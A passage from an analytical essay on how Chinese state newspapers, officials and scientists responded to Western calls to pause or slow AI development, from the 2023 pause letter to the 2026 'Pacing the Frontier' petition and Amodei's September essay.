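Das argued in the Indian outlet Firstpost on 5 April 2023 that China had an ulterior motive: it was losing the AI race and so had a reason to want it stopped. Das first discussed Musk, who had left OpenAI after Tesla's own AI work created a conflict of interest. Reports described Musk as furious at ChatGPT's success, and he had begun hiring a team to build a rival. Das thought China was in a similar position because Chinese companies could not get the latest processors and Baidu had pulled out of a public showing of Ernie Bot at the last moment.

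A better argument than Das's is that a six-month pause would not have affected Chinese companies if they were two years behind GPT-4, as Zhou Hongyi of 360 thought. A Chinese state newspaper could therefore applaud the pause without disadvantaging anyone in China. Gong's column, which describes the AI race as an American affair, can easily be read this way.

But the Chinese companies did mind, and their executives rejected the pause within about a day. They may have misread the letter or feared restrictions at home, but keeping the explanation on those grounds means giving up one of its two predictions.

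State newspapers' coverage was also poorly suited to slowing American AI development. China Daily began by reporting that Chinese executives wanted to take the lead in global competition, which its editors would have been unlikely to do if they had wanted to slow down OpenAI. No Chinese writer is known to have argued that the Americans in particular should stop.

### Articles for foreigners

Both known opinion pieces in favour of the letter are in English, and Chinese officials also spoke about AI risk in striking terms to foreign audiences that year. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research institute worried about superhuman AI, collects examples. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng told the council that AI posed a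 risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and Global Times published his remarks on its English site the next day. MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, so the memo doesn't show how typical these were.

The Chinese edition of Global Times is the obvious counterexample to the idea that the warnings were a ploy to fool foreigners, because its headline about AI wiping out humanity was blunter than anything in the English edition. Karson Elmgren, a co-author of the Carnegie paper on China's AI safety institute, makes a broader reply in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a Logogram newsletter post about three prominent scientists. Most of Elmgren's sources are in Chinese and on local platforms, and many are speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences in China that nobody promoted in English. Elmgren concludes that even if the warnings were a ploy,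 their main effect was on opinion in China.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only once machines rivalled human intelligence, but had "already lost control" while machines were still rudimentary. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has called for spending as much on responding to risks as on development, though he doubted this would happen.

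Logogram also lists Huang as a signatory of the pause letter, which supports the second-hand report from 2023. In mid-2025 Huang credited the letter with delaying GPT-5. Elmgren finds this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. In the same interview Huang said that the right response to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, which is an odd position for someone who had signed a call for a six-month pause.

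Elmgren's reply effectively answers the idea that Chinese worry about AI is a show for foreigners. It answers the narrower claim about newspapers less well, because a scientist can give a speech in Beijing without an editor's approval. Elmgren also chose three of the most outspoken scientists, and concedes that some experts may talk about safety partly to join a global class of far-sighted thinkers.

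Chinese university publications are a form of evidence somewhere between speeches and newspaper articles. In May 2024 Tsinghua's school of public policy translated a Science article on managing extreme AI risks for Chinese readers. Tsinghua SPPM's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024) ("Our school's Professor Xue Lan joins 25 experts in publishing a major article in Science") named Xue, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin alongside Bengio and Hinton in its introduction. Tsinghua AIR did much the same two years later for the London declaration.

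The pattern that supports this explanation may also result from the searches finding English articles more easily. If China Daily's item first ran in Chinese, the best example of support aimed at foreigners would instead be an example of support aimed at domestic readers.

### What the leaders said in 2025 and 2026

Xi told a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025 that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities, according to CSET's translation of the readout. He wanted systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. This was more specific than the few words on risk in the 2023 readout, though most of the 2025 text was still about development. "Controllable" was still ambiguous, since Xi used it both for home-grown chips and software and for AI itself.

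Xi went further on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for AI that is "always under human control", as MIRI quotes him. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, that this was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had raised the idea about future technologies in general. Outsiders had seen only summaries of his most substantial earlier speeches on AI, but Xinhua published this one in English the same day, as Xi's (2026) *Full text*.

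Arcesati doubts that Xi meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by the term. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was more struck that Xi gave the warning a prominent place, because leaders used to leave safety until the end of a speech or mention it in a list.

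If editors wait for leaders to supply the words, "loss of control" should have spread through the newspapers after 17 July. Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026), an editorial published abroad in English the next day, does not fit this prediction. It reduced Xi's point about risk to making AI "secure and controllable", which is close to the 2018 formula, and gave far more space to colonialism and the success of Chinese models such as DeepSeek. But one editorial for foreigners is not enough to reject the explanation, and Chinese-language newspapers may have repeated the new phrase.

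### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025, six months after the study session, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. Its signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably". This went much further than a six-month pause because it had no end date. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, and that a broad range of news outlets had covered the letter.

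Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed, according to *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, a report in South Korea's Asia Business Daily. With Yao, Chinese editors had a more eminent local name to use than in March 2023. The leadership had also recently encouraged them to discuss AI risk.

Known coverage of the extinction statement is nevertheless thinner than that of the pause letter. The main example is Peng Fei's interview with Zeng, which China Daily excerpted about four months late. Peng's newspaper, People's Daily, is more authoritative than any newspaper known to have discussed either 2023 document in detail. It is unknown whether any mainland newspaper reported that Yao and Zhang had signed.

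AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, did not mention the statement in its review of that autumn. Concordia's head, Brian Tse, had signed the extinction statement, so lack of interest is an unlikely reason. But the newsletter mostly covers Chinese policy and research, and its writers may have thought an American petition was outside its scope. They did report an interview in which Li Yan, of a leading national security think tank, both warned of losing control over advanced AI and sharply criticised American technology policy.

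### Pacing the Frontier

The next petition, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026, eleven days after Xi's speech. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed it, asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow down AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signatories.

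Fortune China published Nolan's (2026) *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏* ("Leading AI figures call on the US government to regulate the pace of AI development") in translation on 5 August. The translation took a week to appear, compared with four days for Bove's article on the extinction statement in 2023. The translator rendered "pacing" as 调控, the word Chinese officials use for steering the economy. This makes the proposal sound familiar, and much less drastic than the 2023 headlines about halting all research.

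The translation says the signatories feared AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control. It names nobody from a Chinese institution, but this petition was for employees of the leading labs, so professors such as Zeng and Zhang were not obvious candidates. The omission can't be compared fairly with those of 2023.

*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found "some" coverage in mainstream Chinese media of that summer's calls to slow down, which also included statements by Altman and Anthropic executives. It cites a WeChat post and an article on The Paper. The calls prompted no official statement or major policy debate.

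| Document | Latest leadership statement on AI risk | Known coverage in China |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Xi's speech, October 2018 | Full translations within about a day, English opinion pieces, a page in Wenhui Daily |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Politburo, April 2023 | Fortune China, both editions of Global Times |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Politburo study session, April 2025 | A People's Daily commentator's interview with Zeng |
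| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Xi's speech, July 2026 | Fortune China and some mainstream reports |

On this evidence, clearer leadership statements did not lead to fuller coverage of the petitions. The comparison is rough because nobody has searched equally hard for all four.

### The September essay

State newspapers eventually responded to the idea of a slowdown with hostility. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman and Musk quickly backed it. Amodei argued that America could slow down only as far as its lead over "authoritarian regimes", chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, allowed. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train on the output of American models.

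Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" by midday on 14 September, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson called it "fearmongering" the same day. The ministry usually holds its briefings in the afternoon, so Global Times probably published its criticism first. China Daily said Amodei wanted "to blunt China's AI advance", as Morales (2026) reported in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. China Daily had called for a suspension button in April 2023.

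Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an English article published on 18 September, accused the American executives of having "an ulterior motive", to keep their market dominance. Das had used the same phrase about China in 2023. The Global Times reporters offered somewhat better evidence than Das, pointing out that the companies were still buying computing power and releasing new models. But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down together and still keep competing until that happens.

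The change of tone is weaker evidence than it first appears that China liked a pause only while it would mainly bind Americans. A general slowdown would have cost Chinese companies a great deal by September 2026, but Chinese models were just as strong in July, when Amodei and more than a thousand others signed a petition about pacing and the government did not react. The main difference in September was that Amodei combined the proposal with an attack on the party and a request for export controls. Sheehan and Zhuang also find that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how he described China, and only lightly about slowing down.

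The two cases also differ in that the essay was bigger news and Amodei wanted labs to slow down, whereas the petition's signatories had asked only for the means to do so. Some American politicians also made the hostile interpretation easier. Another Global Times article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quoted the Speaker of the US House of Representatives as saying that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge over China. Chinese experts told Qi that both American camps wanted to contain China.

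Chinese officials were still worried about the technology itself. That same month TC260, the country's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity, warned of AI that improves itself and might exceed "human anticipation and control". The July petitioners had described a very similar danger.

The wider Chinese press was calmer than the state newspapers. Sheehan and Zhuang describe much of the technology and business coverage as factual, and technology and policy specialists as generally sceptical. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown would work. The second group resembles the sceptics in Zeng's 2023 survey.

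### Stronger models and a larger audience

The technical gap that Zhou described in 2023 had narrowed considerably by then. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek's R1 model put Chinese AI at the global frontier in early 2025 and gave the country's leaders new confidence. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) reported that by mid-2026 DeepSeek's V4 model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many tasks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model during the week of Xi's speech.

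Lu argues in DigiChina that stronger Chinese models made officials take safety more seriously, because the risks of the most advanced systems had seemed distant while Chinese companies lagged. Stronger models also gave China more to lose from a slowdown, so they may have encouraged both warnings about AI and opposition to a pause in Chinese coverage. Neither Gong nor the China Daily writer had to weigh that potential loss in 2023.

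Chinese readers had also become more used to Western warnings. AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese articles about two recent essays probably reached more than a million people for each essay. One was an earlier essay by Amodei, from January 2026. The WeChat account AI Era described him as "gentle and elegant", and eight months later state newspapers called him a cold warrior.

Chinese scientists' own views were still divided in December 2026. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), citing a South China Morning Post report, says that Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". Two days earlier, Amodei had disclosed that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next large model by at least six weeks. Gao's position resembles Zhou's from 2023, except that Gao would restrict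 systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own objectives, which are among the systems the pause letter's signatories feared. Xue Lan, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance that one of their models would cross such a line.
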